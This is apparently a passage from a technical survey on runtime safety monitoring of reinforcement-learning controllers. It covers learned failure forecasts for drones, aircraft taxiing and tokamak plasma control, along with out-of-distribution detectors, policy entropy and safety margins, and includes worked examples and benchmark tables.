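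In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) used a value function of this kind to decide when a six-rotor drone should switch from its autopilot to a backup that turns off the motors and opens a parachute. They treated the autopilot as a black box and trained only the switch. The penalty was 1 for leaving the permitted flight region and a smaller amount, α, for opening the parachute. The switch opens the parachute when the expected penalty for continuing exceeds the penalty for stopping, so α works much like an alarm threshold.

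They avoided a neural network here because it would have added a second black box to verify. Their value function is a weighted sum of the drone's velocity, the direction and distance of the nearest boundary, the wind, and whether the parachute is already open. It consistently did better in their experiments than a hand-designed switch.

Random exploration caused a problem in training that will affect most critics attached to an emergency stop. RL usually explores by taking occasional random actions. Suppose 1% of steps are random, half of those open the parachute, and a flight lasts 1,000 steps. The chance of at least one random deployment is then 1 − 0.995^1000, or over 99%. Once the parachute is open, nobody can find out whether the autopilot would have recovered.

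The switch's value function also differs slightly from F_h. It assumes the parachute will remain available later, so a state counts as bad only if waiting makes things worse. We could go further and ask whether any sequence of actions would still avoid failure.

### When failure is already inevitable

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) builds on the viability kernel, the set of states from which some choice of actions can avoid failure forever. The states outside it include the failures themselves and states where nothing has gone wrong yet but failure is certain.

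Their toy example is a spaceship that hovers above a planet whose gravity gets stronger near the ground. The ship has five possible heights, numbered as states 1 to 5 from the top down, and at each step it can fall freely or use one of two levels of thrust. State 5 is a crash. In state 4 the ship is still in the air, but neither level of thrust can prevent a crash. In state 3 exactly one action avoids a crash, and the ship can never climb back to state 1 or 2.

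A distance sensor would still show some margin in state 4, but a useful alarm has to come in state 3 or earlier. Heim and colleagues therefore measure safety by the number of actions that keep the system viable, which is 1 in state 3 and 0 in state 4. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, they use the size of the safe range instead of a count.

The measure is learned without a model of the physics. If an action leads straight to failure, its score is 0. Otherwise, its score is the current estimate of how many safe actions the next state offers. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the scores of untried actions and gives the uncertainty of each estimate.

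If the first estimates are too pessimistic, the method may rule out a safe action and never correct the mistake. If they are too optimistic, the system keeps crashing. The solution was to keep two sets of supposedly safe actions, a looser one for updating the estimates and a stricter one for choosing what to try next.

In simulation, the method nearly recovered the true measure for a more realistic version of the spaceship after 250 trials, and learned a conservative approximation of it for a simple running robot after 500. In both cases, about 8% of trials ended in failure. Both systems had only one state variable and one action, and how to scale the method up remained an open question. The method also doesn't guarantee safety until learning is complete, so Heim and colleagues recommend it for machines whose failures are costly but not critical.

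The viability measure describes the machine and its surroundings, so retraining the policy doesn't change it. This is an advantage over F_h, but it means the measure doesn't show whether a policy will take the safe actions available to it. Suppose that the four-state vehicle could always escape from Near by reversing. Near would then be viable under both policies, although the new one crashes from there far more often. An operator would ideally have both F_h, to judge what the current controller is likely to do, and the viability measure, to judge whether failure could still be avoided.

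### Forecasting the margin itself

A third approach predicts future values of the physical margin. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) tests this on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a simple hand-written controller steers. The network learned from labelled examples rather than by RL, but the monitor doesn't depend on how the network was trained.

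The aircraft has to stay within 5 metres of the centreline, so the safety metric is

y = |distance from centreline| − 5,

and a value of zero or more is a violation. The forecaster receives the recent values of y, the recent outputs of the camera network, and facts about the situation such as the time of day and the cloud cover. It then predicts y for each of the next h steps. If the largest predicted value is zero or more, the monitor raises an alarm.

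The forecaster predicts a range of likely values at each step, and Sharifi and colleagues use the least safe end of that range. Suppose the central forecast is y = −1, or 4 metres from the centreline, with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 5% chance that y exceeds −1 + 1.645 × 0.8 ≈ 0.3. A monitor using this upper value would raise an alarm, but one using the central forecast would not.

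They generated 1,996 simulated taxi runs, each lasting about 200 seconds. In many of them, the aircraft followed an imaginary line parallel to the real centreline and more than 5 metres from it. Of the four types of forecaster they compared, a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for time series, was the most accurate at predicting violations when it forecast only as far ahead as the minimum time needed to react. This is the shortest useful horizon, and an operator who wants more time should expect less accuracy.

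Developers who buy a trained component can use this method because it doesn't need access to the network's weights or training data. It also monitors the system's safety, which a network error doesn't always threaten. For example, if a car mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance, nobody is in danger. But the forecaster learns from runs of one controller, so like F_h it needs new data when that controller changes.

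### A plasma forecast inside an RL controller

Fusion researchers have used a learned model that forecasts failure to train an RL controller for a tokamak. This doughnut-shaped machine uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot ionized gas. Higher pressure produces more fusion but can set off a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect. This can lead to a disruption, the sudden loss of the whole plasma. Physics simulations of tearing are much too slow to run during an experiment.

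Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, worked with DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They first trained a network on past experiments to predict how likely tearing is 25 milliseconds after a given control action. They call its output, which lies between 0 and 1, the tearability T. This network then served as the simulator in which an RL controller learned to set the heating power and the shape of the plasma. The reward was

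R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where β is a normalized plasma pressure and k is a limit on the tearability. With k = 0.5, a pressure of 2.3 earns 2.3 when T is 0.4 but −0.1 when T is 0.6. The sharp drop teaches the controller to put staying under the limit ahead of raising the pressure.

Seo and colleagues tested three tearability limits (k) on the real machine. With k = 0.5, tearability stayed just below the limit and the plasma lasted until the planned end. With k = 0.7, the controller pushed the pressure harder early on and tearability then stayed at about 0.7, but the plasma survived. The most cautious controller, with k = 0.2, failed. It kept tearability under 0.2 for five seconds, and then a large instability ended the run.

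Analysis afterwards showed that the forecast had worked. The predicted risk rose 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the heating power. But the power was already at a minimum that engineers had set for other reasons and left out of the training. The cautious controller kept cutting power, so it often hit this minimum. In Heim and colleagues' terms, the controller was running out of safe actions while the predicted risk was still low. The share of time that the power spent at its minimum might have been a useful second indicator.

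The stronger evidence that the RL controller helped comes from the number of disruptions. In the same session, every earlier run except a deliberately low-pressure one had ended in a disruption. After the controller took over, only two runs did. One was the k = 0.2 run, and the other followed an unrelated loss of control over the plasma current. The runs were few and not randomly assigned, but a disruption is a physical event that does not depend on a model. The study also found that the controller's actions lowered the tearability 98.6% of the time on unstable examples from past data. This result deserves less weight because the network that calculated the tearability had also supplied the training reward.

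Measurement errors also matter, because changing the measured electron density by 10% shifted the tearability by about 20%. That is enough to push a controller operating just below the tearability limit past it.

### What followed the tokamak experiment

In the 2024 experiment, the team used the forecast during training and calculated the tearability of the test runs afterwards. The next controller used the forecast live and had no RL policy. It compares the predicted risk with preset thresholds and redirects microwave beams to stabilize the plasma when the risk is too high. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) describes both designs.

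*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) explains the forecast behind it, which is a close real-world counterpart of F_h. The forecast gives the probability of tearing within any horizon the user chooses. The method comes from medical statistics, where it estimates how long patients will survive. For each moment in a past run, the model learns from the time remaining and from whether the run ended in tearing. Unlike F_h, the forecast draws on runs with many control settings, so it reflects how people used to operate the machine and may be off for a controller that behaves differently.

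The data covered 6,050 runs, 1,476 of them with tearing. The model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning it had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen failing case higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. At a typical threshold, the model gave more than 500 milliseconds of warning for most of the instabilities it caught, which is enough time to redirect the beams, since that takes about 200 milliseconds.

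In an experiment with 11 runs, the forecast was right in nine. Three of the nine repeated conditions that had previously caused tearing, and redirecting the beams prevented it. In the two failures, a different kind of instability set off the tearing, and the model had no input that would have revealed it. Farre-Kaga and colleagues had reasonably left out the magnetic signals that show such instabilities, because they had used these signals to label the training data and did not want the model to rely on them.

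*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a larger system at DIII-D that now includes the forecast. When the predicted risk passes 10%, the first microwave source switches from its normal job to suppressing tearing, and the second follows at 20%, so a weak warning triggers only a small response. A separate RL controller runs in the same system, and hard limits apply to its commands too. If an essential sensor fails, the affected model and controller stop issuing commands, although the designers concede that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action.

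The American Nuclear Society's *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports a warning time of about 200 milliseconds for one of the experiments. Only a machine can respond in that time. In SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, one of the designers estimates that a focused human operator needs seconds to respond, whereas PACMAN typically completes a cycle in 20 milliseconds.

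### Learning about failures that hardly ever happen

All these methods learn from failures, so their estimates should be worst where failures are rarest. The successes so far come from systems that fail often, so they are weak evidence that the methods work when failures are rare. Tearing occurred in 24% of the tokamak runs, the taxiing aircraft broke its distance limit in 52% of scenarios, and Heim and colleagues' systems failed in 8% of trials.

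A vehicle on public roads must crash very rarely, which makes its crash rate hard to estimate. If it crashes on one trip in 10,000, estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million trips. If a team drives 10,000 trips without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Both examples concern the average rate over all trips, but a critic has to estimate the risk separately for each kind of situation.

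The objection is weaker if the estimate only has to work as a warning. A critic that outputs 0.02 when the true probability is 0.002 can't supply a probability for a safety case, but its output may still rise when failure becomes more likely. A more serious problem is a type of failure that is missing from the data or can't be detected from the inputs, as in the two tokamak runs that were forecast incorrectly.

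Near misses provide more data than crashes because they are more frequent. Antonsson cites a US study of 100 cars that recorded roughly 30 near-crashes for every crash. But the study defined a near-crash by a rapid evasive manoeuvre. A policy that fails to respond to an obstacle will hit it without making such a manoeuvre, and the count will omit its near misses.

Failures in simulation do no real damage. Sharifi and colleagues spread their simulated scenarios evenly over lighting, cloud and starting position instead of waiting for difficult combinations to occur. The simulator will be wrong in places, and Heim and colleagues show one way to limit the effect of its errors. Their model of the running robot had a spring that was 20% too soft, but they used it only to judge how quickly safety changes from one situation to the next. To learn the level of safety itself, they started from an operating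 point known to work and ran trials.

Conservative estimates help when the model's predictions are uncertain and its uncertainty estimates are realistic. In an unfamiliar situation, the upper end of a forecast can be as wrong as its centre, which is one reason to detect such situations separately. Caution also leaves a controller less room to adjust. For example, the tokamak controller with k = 0.2 reached its minimum heating power and could not reduce it further.

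The remaining option is to search for failures deliberately by starting runs in dangerous states, as the verification team did with the delivery vehicle. The resulting failure rate is too high to use directly, but the recursion shows how to correct it. The four-state vehicle with its original policy enters Near for the first time after one step with probability 0.2, leaving two steps in which to crash. It enters after two steps with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, leaving one. So

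F₃(Far) = 0.2 × F₂(Near) + 0.14 × F₁(Near) = 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.14 × 0.2 = 0.080,

as before. Engineers can estimate the chance of reaching Near from ordinary runs, and the chance of crashing from runs that start there. If the vehicle comes near an obstacle only once in 1,000 runs, this saves an enormous amount of testing.

Starting the vehicle directly in a dangerous state works only if that start resembles how the vehicle would really get there. A vehicle placed at rest beside an obstacle may be much safer than one that arrives at full speed. Someone also has to think of the dangerous states beforehand.

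Fusion research will eventually test how well these remedies work. DIII-D is a research machine that can tolerate disruptions, and its forecasting models were trained on more than a thousand runs with tearing. ITER, the much larger international tokamak under construction in France, cannot collect data this way because, according to Seo and colleagues, even a few disruptions could damage it irreversibly. Its sensors and controls will also differ from DIII-D's. Its operators will need a forecast that works from the start, even though almost all the failures in the training data will have happened on other machines.

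## Detecting situations the controller was not trained for

Risk estimates learned from past failures are least reliable in situations that the training data did not cover. A novelty detector can flag those situations. Developers fit it to recordings of normal operation, and it raises an alarm when new data differ too much from those recordings. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution (OOD).

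The approach is attractive when nobody understands the controller, because it doesn't require a list of possible failures or an explanation of how the policy chooses its actions. It might catch the parked cars that confused the road-crossing agent. The reasoning, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), is that neural networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. Safety authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency have stressed the need for this kind of monitoring. The policy's output doesn't show whether an input is unfamiliar, because the policy produces an action for any input, as Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can you trust your Agent?*

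### Why it is not enough to check each state

Most work on novelty detection concerns image classifiers, which have a fixed list of classes. A picture of a frog, for example, is clearly outside the task of a program that sorts cats from dogs. RL has no such list, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) notes that many different policies may be equally good, so an input has no single correct answer.

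A controller's actions affect what it observes next, so it is natural to check transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. A fault can alter the transitions even when each state looks normal. For example, if a vehicle's position readings arrive half a second late, each reading is still an ordinary position.

A competent policy can make faults harder to detect by compensating for them. Haider and colleagues (2023) trained an RL policy to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then introduced severe faults such as a strong force on the pole. The policy compensated so well that it lost only 2% of its reward, and the cart and pole stayed in familiar states. A detector that measured the distance from each state to the nearest training states had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, while one that checked transitions between states reached 0.96. An operator would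 want to know about such a fault because the policy may have little capacity left to compensate for another.

### Four ways to score novelty

Each of the following detectors calculates a score at every time step and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The formulas follow *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), which compares the detectors.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a reading x is from the average normal reading μ:

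z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ).

The matrix Σ records how much each quantity normally varies and how the quantities vary together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. Suppose a delivery vehicle usually drives fast only when obstacles are far away, and its speed and distance from the nearest obstacle have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the score (ignoring λ) is 0.2/0.19, or about 1. If the speed is one standard deviation above average and the distance is one below, the score is 3.8/0.19, or 20, because the combination is unusual even though neither value is unusual alone.

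A transition model predicts what each action will do, and its error serves as the score. The version that Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023 trains five networks on recorded transitions. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a range of likely next states, and the detector draws 200 samples from it. The score is the squared error of the best of these 1,000 predictions:

z_t = min over m and k of ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}^(m,k)‖²,

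where m numbers the networks and k the samples. Using the minimum means that one good prediction is enough for a transition to count as familiar. This score is available only after the action has taken effect.

Ensemble disagreement also uses several networks that predict the next state, but it measures how much their predictions differ from the average prediction s̄:

z_t = (1/M) Σ_m ‖ŝ_{t+1}^(m) − s̄_{t+1}‖².

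This measures disagreement about what will happen next, not about which action to take. The formula doesn't use the actual next state, so a detector could raise the alarm before the controller acts, but it can also miss a fault for the same reason. If a wheel loses its grip, the state and the command may both be familiar, and the networks will then make similar predictions that are all wrong. When Haider and colleagues scored the spread of the predictions instead of their error, the AUROC on four simulated machines was 0.48 to 0.74, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for the error.

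A slow drift may never cause a single large error. The cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954, adds up small ones:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k).

Here e_t is the quantity being tracked, such as a prediction error, ν is its normal average, and k is an allowance for noise. Suppose that ν is 1.0, k is 0.2 and the alarm level is 1.4. A fault begins at step 5 and raises the average error to 1.5:

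| Step | Error e | e − ν − k | Cumulative sum g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The alarm goes off at step 9, the fifth step of the fault. An alarm that required a single error above 2.0 would not have gone off. In general, if the average error rises by d, the sum grows by about d − k per step, so it reaches the alarm level H after about H/(d − k) steps. In the example, that is 1.4/0.3, or about 4.7 steps.

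The method assumes that the normal average stays the same throughout a run. If errors always rise to 1.3 towards the end of a run, the sum grows by 0.1 per step and sets off the alarm after about 15 steps, although nothing is wrong.

### The OOD-RL-Bench comparison

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft fires its engines to land gently. They trained one RL policy and fitted every detector to 30 of its normal runs. They introduced nine types of anomaly, each in 20 runs of up to 500 steps, with the anomaly starting at step 166. Five types altered the recorded observations after the run. The other four altered the simulation during the run, so the policy responded to them.

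Detector scores can rise during a run even if nothing goes wrong. One of the eight detectors, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.81 for distinguishing late steps from early ones in runs with no anomaly. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each anomalous step with the same time step of a matching run without the anomaly. With this comparison, that detector's average AUROC dropped from 0.90 to 0.54.

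The table shows which detector had the highest AUROC for each anomaly and which raised the alarm soonest. "Window statistics" summarizes recent steps using features such as their average, range and slope. "State density" measures how common a state was in normal runs. A delay of 334 steps, the longest possible, means that no alarm came before the run ended.

| Anomaly | Highest AUROC | Its average delay (steps) | Shortest average delay (steps) |
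|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Window statistics, 0.999 | 0.1 | Same detector |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Window statistics, 0.998 | 0.9 | Same detector |
| Readings shuffled over time | Window statistics, 0.999 | 0.0 | Same detector |
| Sudden shift in all readings | State density, 0.997 | 0.0 | Mahalanobis, 0.0 (AUROC 0.981) |
| Delayed readings | Transition error, 0.697 | 322.8 | Window statistics, 72.6 (0.533) |
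| Engine control stuck | State density, 0.919 | 45.3 | Mahalanobis, 32.1 (0.889) |
| All movements enlarged | Transition error, 0.927 | 297.3 | Window statistics, 26.9 (0.899) |
| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Transition error, 0.636 | 334.0 | Cumulative sum, 145.9 (0.470) |
| Movements gradually enlarged | Transition error, 0.869 | 326.1 | Window statistics, 81.3 (0.799) |

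Changes in how the spacecraft moves were harder to detect than corrupted readings, which were mostly easy. Transition error had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, but also the longest average delay, 272 steps. That delay is largely due to its threshold, which was set to the largest error in a held-out set of normal transitions. A lower threshold would give earlier alarms but also more false alarms.

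A short detection delay can be just as misleading. The cumulative sum reacted fastest when only the main engine's effect changed, but its AUROC there was below 0.5, so its alarms were not informative. Its AUROC averaged 0.495 overall, compared with 0.720 for ensemble disagreement and 0.649 for the Mahalanobis distance. It did not rank first even for gradual change, which it should suit best. Its score tended to rise during normal runs, which may partly explain these results.

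These rankings come from one policy in one simulation. A follow-up by the same team, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026), tested 15 detectors in six simulations, with ten policies in each. The team's new detector, which used one model to predict the next state and another to infer the previous one, had the highest AUROC, 0.958, on four anomaly types. Removing the backward model made no significant difference to the AUROC and shortened the delay, so the team recommends the simpler version.

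Averaging the score over the last 20 steps helped most, adding 0.040 to the AUROC at a middle level of severity. Comparing each score with its normal value at the same time step added 0.009. Including the action added only 0.010, perhaps because a fixed policy tends to take the same action in the same state, so the state already indicates the action. In an earlier pilot that used a single policy and didn't match time steps, including the action had seemed to add 0.09.

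### A detector with two statistics

A smudge on a camera lens causes much the same error at every step. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a detector based on one-step prediction can miss such errors because each one may be small. They tested this by replacing random noise with noise that was correlated over time but no stronger. The transition model of Haider and colleagues had an average AUROC of only 0.59 when the noise affected observations. Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, which calculates 794 features from the last ten steps, did better in nearly every test.

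Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, cut the 794 features to two. For each state variable, DEEDEE calculates the average of the last ten readings and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the others:

similarity = s · exp(−Σ_i (x_latest − x_i)² / σ²),

where s and σ are settings that the developer chooses. A standard anomaly-detection method then turns the two numbers into a score. On 24 tests with time-correlated noise, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than the transition model in 23 and a higher one than DEXTER in 16, with one tie. It trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the transition model and 20 for DEXTER.

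The transition model scored at least 0.95 on four of the five types of severe fault in a simulated robot arm, while DEEDEE scored 0.65 to 0.72. So two statistics can match heavier detectors on some anomalies but not all.

DEEDEE's good results also call for caution. The study compared steps before and after an anomaly began in the same run, and a score's natural rise during a run can distort that comparison. On a simulated pushing task, DEEDEE had an AUROC of 0.85 for both minor and severe faults that shifted the robot's actions. A detector that responds to the fault should normally detect the severe one more easily. The equal scores don't prove that time in the run explains the results, but a test with matched time steps would settle the question.

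### A guarantee and its conditions

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that uses five networks trained to reconstruct each next state, given the state before it. The developers record the reconstruction errors during normal operation, sort them from smallest to largest, and set the threshold to the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

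With a single network and δ = 0.05, for example, the guarantee requires a threshold that only 5% of normal errors fall below. If unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as normal ones, the detector will catch at least 95% of them, but it will also raise an alarm on 95% of normal transitions.

Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold reduces false alarms, but not by enough. Each network's error is below the threshold on about 5% of normal transitions, so at least one of the five errors is below it on at most 25% of them. At least 75% of normal transitions therefore still cause an alarm. By the same reasoning, the detection rate could fall as low as 75%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

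The guarantee also depends on calibration data that represent normal operation under the current policy, so engineers have to repeat the calibration after retraining. The AUROC is better evidence that the detector is useful. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 across four simulations, and in each one it was higher than the AUROC of all four competing detectors.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

All these results measure how well a detector finds a change. An operator needs to know whether the change is dangerous, and Haider and colleagues argued in 2024 that the answer depends partly on what counts as "unknown". They describe several competing definitions:

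- anything that did not occur in training, even a single new transition
- a state far from every training state
- a sequence of states and actions unlike those in training
- a process that responds differently to the same actions
- a changed property of the surroundings, such as friction
- a change in meaning, such as a new kind of object
- a situation with a different expected reward
- a different task, such as throwing boxes instead of picking them up

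The strictest definition gives the strongest assurance but allows the policy no generalization. Each of the other definitions leads to a different kind of detector, which may miss situations that are unknown under the rest.

To test the consequences, Haider and colleagues trained an RL policy for a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 normal runs. They then changed the box or its position in five ways, with 100 runs for each. They counted a run as safety-critical if the box fell to the floor or fell more than 10 centimetres onto the table.

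The study compared three detectors, based on the distance to the nearest training state, the error in predicting a sequence of states, and the transition error. It measured how well each detector separated changed runs from normal ones, and then whether each raised the alarm in time to prevent the box from falling. To find the deadline for the alarm, the study replayed each run in which the box fell, freezing the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the box no longer fell. The deadline was the last step at which freezing the arm worked, on average 10 to 20 steps before the fall.

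Each cell gives the AUROC for detecting the change, followed by the share of safety-critical runs with an alarm before the deadline:

| Change | Nearest state | Sequence error | Transition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 0.99 / 83% | 0.99 / 94% | 0.99 / 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 0.76 / 10% | 0.77 / 13% | 0.78 / 43% |
| Sphere instead of box | 0.97 / 58% | 0.98 / 69% | 0.98 / 81% |
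| Box near the table's edge | 0.83 / 92% | 0.73 / 67% | 0.77 / 75% |
| Moving box | 0.95 / 18% | 0.98 / 32% | 0.98 / 29% |
| Average | 0.90 / 52% | 0.89 / 55% | 0.90 / 65% |

The three detectors have similar AUROC scores but differ in how well they give timely warnings. Transition error is clearly the best at this for the heavy box, whose weight can be detected only once the arm touches it. The simplest detector is the best for a box near the edge, because the box's position is unusual from the first step. The figures for the moving box are low partly because the response, freezing the arm, could prevent only 27 of the 68 falls.

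False alarms were a bigger problem. On average, the detectors raised an alarm in 81% to 85% of the runs that did not need one. For example, in 100 runs with the box near the table's edge, it fell in 12. The transition detector gave a timely warning in 9 of those 12, but it also raised an alarm in about 46 of the other 88, so only about one alarm in six was useful. In the false alarms, the detector had correctly picked up that the box was in an unusual place, but the box did not fall. Haider and colleagues call OOD detection "overly sensitive but not very specific".

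Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make the same objection for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. When they doubled the brightness of a set of test images, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. Many may be tolerable if an alarm only makes a robot arm pause for a second, but they could cause accidents if it makes a car stop on a motorway.

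### Failures in familiar situations

The same classifier was wrong on 6.3% of the original images, and a perfect novelty detector would have accepted all of those misclassified images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contain examples that the network gets wrong.

RL controllers also fail in familiar situations. The simulated delivery vehicle sometimes collided even on missions with random starts, the kind it had trained on. Lowering a novelty detector's threshold would not solve this, because these missions may contain nothing new. A vehicle that steers smoothly into a pillar obeys the usual physics, so its transition error can stay low until the impact.

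Changing the data that define "normal" might improve the detector. Guérin and colleagues trained better monitors by first removing the images that the classifier got wrong. For a controller, engineers could fit the detector only to runs that ended safely. This would help if failing runs start to look different early enough, but the detector would then partly estimate the risk of failure, as a safety critic does.

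It may work better to keep the safety critic separate from the novelty detector. The critic can learn to predict failures that appear in its training data, and the detector can indicate when the critic's estimate is no longer reliable. A low risk estimate in an unfamiliar situation should then count as "unknown" instead of "safe".

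## Reading warnings in the controller's outputs and in corrections to them

A novelty detector may detect nothing unusual before a vehicle drives into a pillar under ordinary conditions. Engineers can still examine the policy's outputs, including how it rates the actions it did not choose, and count how often a shield or a human driver has to correct it.

### How sure the policy appears to be

Many RL policies output a probability for each action. Entropy measures how evenly a policy divides its probability among the actions:

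H = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s).

A policy that chooses evenly among four actions has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that gives one action a 97% probability and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.24 bits.

High entropy may mean that the choice doesn't matter, not that the policy is uncertain. In Pong, a policy can split its probability evenly among actions while the ball is far away, because it still has plenty of time to reach the ball. By contrast, *CARL* (2025) reports clearly higher entropy in the states where the choices of language-model agents were most critical. *DiVeR* (2026) samples several possible actions from a robot policy and finds that the variation among them correlates with how critical the moment is. Engineers therefore have to find out what high entropy means in their own system before they set an alarm on it.

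Entropy also depends on how developers trained the policy. PPO, a common RL algorithm, often includes an entropy bonus so that the policy keeps exploring. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) searched for good training configurations for a simulated vehicle. The weight of this bonus ranged from 0.013 to 0.029 across the best five. Two policies that drive equally well could therefore differ in entropy. Some algorithms train policies that output a single action, so there is no entropy to measure.

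Low entropy is more dangerous because people can mistake it for safety. The probabilities must add up to 1 even when every action is bad, and training raises the probability of whatever earned reward. A probability of 0.99 shows that training strongly favoured an action, not that the action is 99% likely to be safe. A policy that has learned a wrong rule can follow it with very low entropy until a crash. The output would not reveal the problem, though probes of the network's activations might.

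### Disagreement among several policies

Training several policies from different random starting points can expose some of these confident errors. Suppose three of five policies choose left with 99% probability and the other two choose right with 99%. Each policy has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so each looks confident on its own. But averaging their probabilities gives 59.8% for left and 40.2% for right, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The difference of 0.89 bits comes from the disagreement between the policies.

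Disagreement between policies suggests that training did not settle what to do in this situation, perhaps because it rarely came up. Disagreement can also be harmless, since one policy may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right. Engineers can check whether it is harmless by simulating the outcome of each choice. They should not average the actions, because the average of left and right may go straight into the obstacle.

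The comparison is also flawed because only one policy controls the vehicle. The others are evaluated in situations that their own driving might never have led to, and they may disagree just because they have less experience there.

Agreement between policies is weak evidence of safety, because policies trained in the same simulator with the same reward can learn the same mistake. For example, different kinds of Pong agents learned to follow the opponent's paddle, and a group of them might well have agreed while that paddle was visible.

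### How much a wrong action would cost

Entropy and disagreement are used to judge whether a policy might be wrong, while the gap between its best and worst action values indicates how much a wrong action would matter. The choice is important if braking has a value of 8 and accelerating has a value of −2, but it hardly matters if the values are 8 and 7.9. These values are learned estimates, so a network that doesn't detect the pillar may produce a small gap even when the pillar is directly ahead.

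Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this gap into a number that an operator can interpret. They began by defining the "true criticality" of a moment t as the expected reward lost when n random actions replace the policy's own:

c(t, n) = E[reward with the policy's actions] − E[reward with n random actions from t].

After the n random actions, the policy takes over again. Later rewards count for less, as usual in RL.

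Measuring true criticality requires a simulator that can return to the same moment many times. Grushin and colleagues repeated the random actions until the average loss was 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true value. They also ignored rewards beyond a certain horizon. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of the method, estimates that a horizon of h steps leaves out a fraction γ^h of the loss, where γ is the discount per step. With γ = 0.99, 459 steps are enough to keep the omitted fraction below 1%.

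This is far too slow for a running controller, so the method uses a proxy that is quick to compute. For an agent trained with the APE-X algorithm, the proxy is the largest action value minus the smallest. For one trained with A3C, which outputs probabilities, it is the largest log probability minus the smallest.

A lookup table connects the proxy to true criticality. To build it, Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes and measured both quantities at one moment in each. They chose half the moments at random and the other half to cover the full range of proxy values, because high values are rare. For each proxy value and each n, they estimated the 95th percentile of the loss caused by n random actions.

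The safety margin is the largest number of random actions that keeps this loss within a tolerance ζ. Suppose that, at the current proxy value, the estimated losses are 0.1 for one random action, 0.3 for two and 0.8 for four. With a tolerance of 0.5, the table gives a margin of 2. The true margin might be 3, because this example has no estimate for three actions.

### What the margins showed in BeamRider

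Grushin and colleagues tested the margins on BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. The table gives the average margins over 100 episodes:

| Moment | A3C, tolerance 0.5 | APE-X, tolerance 0.5 | A3C, tolerance 1.0 | APE-X, tolerance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 3.09 | 0.97 | 9.20 | 4.72 |
| 4 steps before death | 0.82 | 0.99 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
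| 2 steps before death | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 1 step before death | 0.53 | 0.00 | 2.48 | 2.00 |

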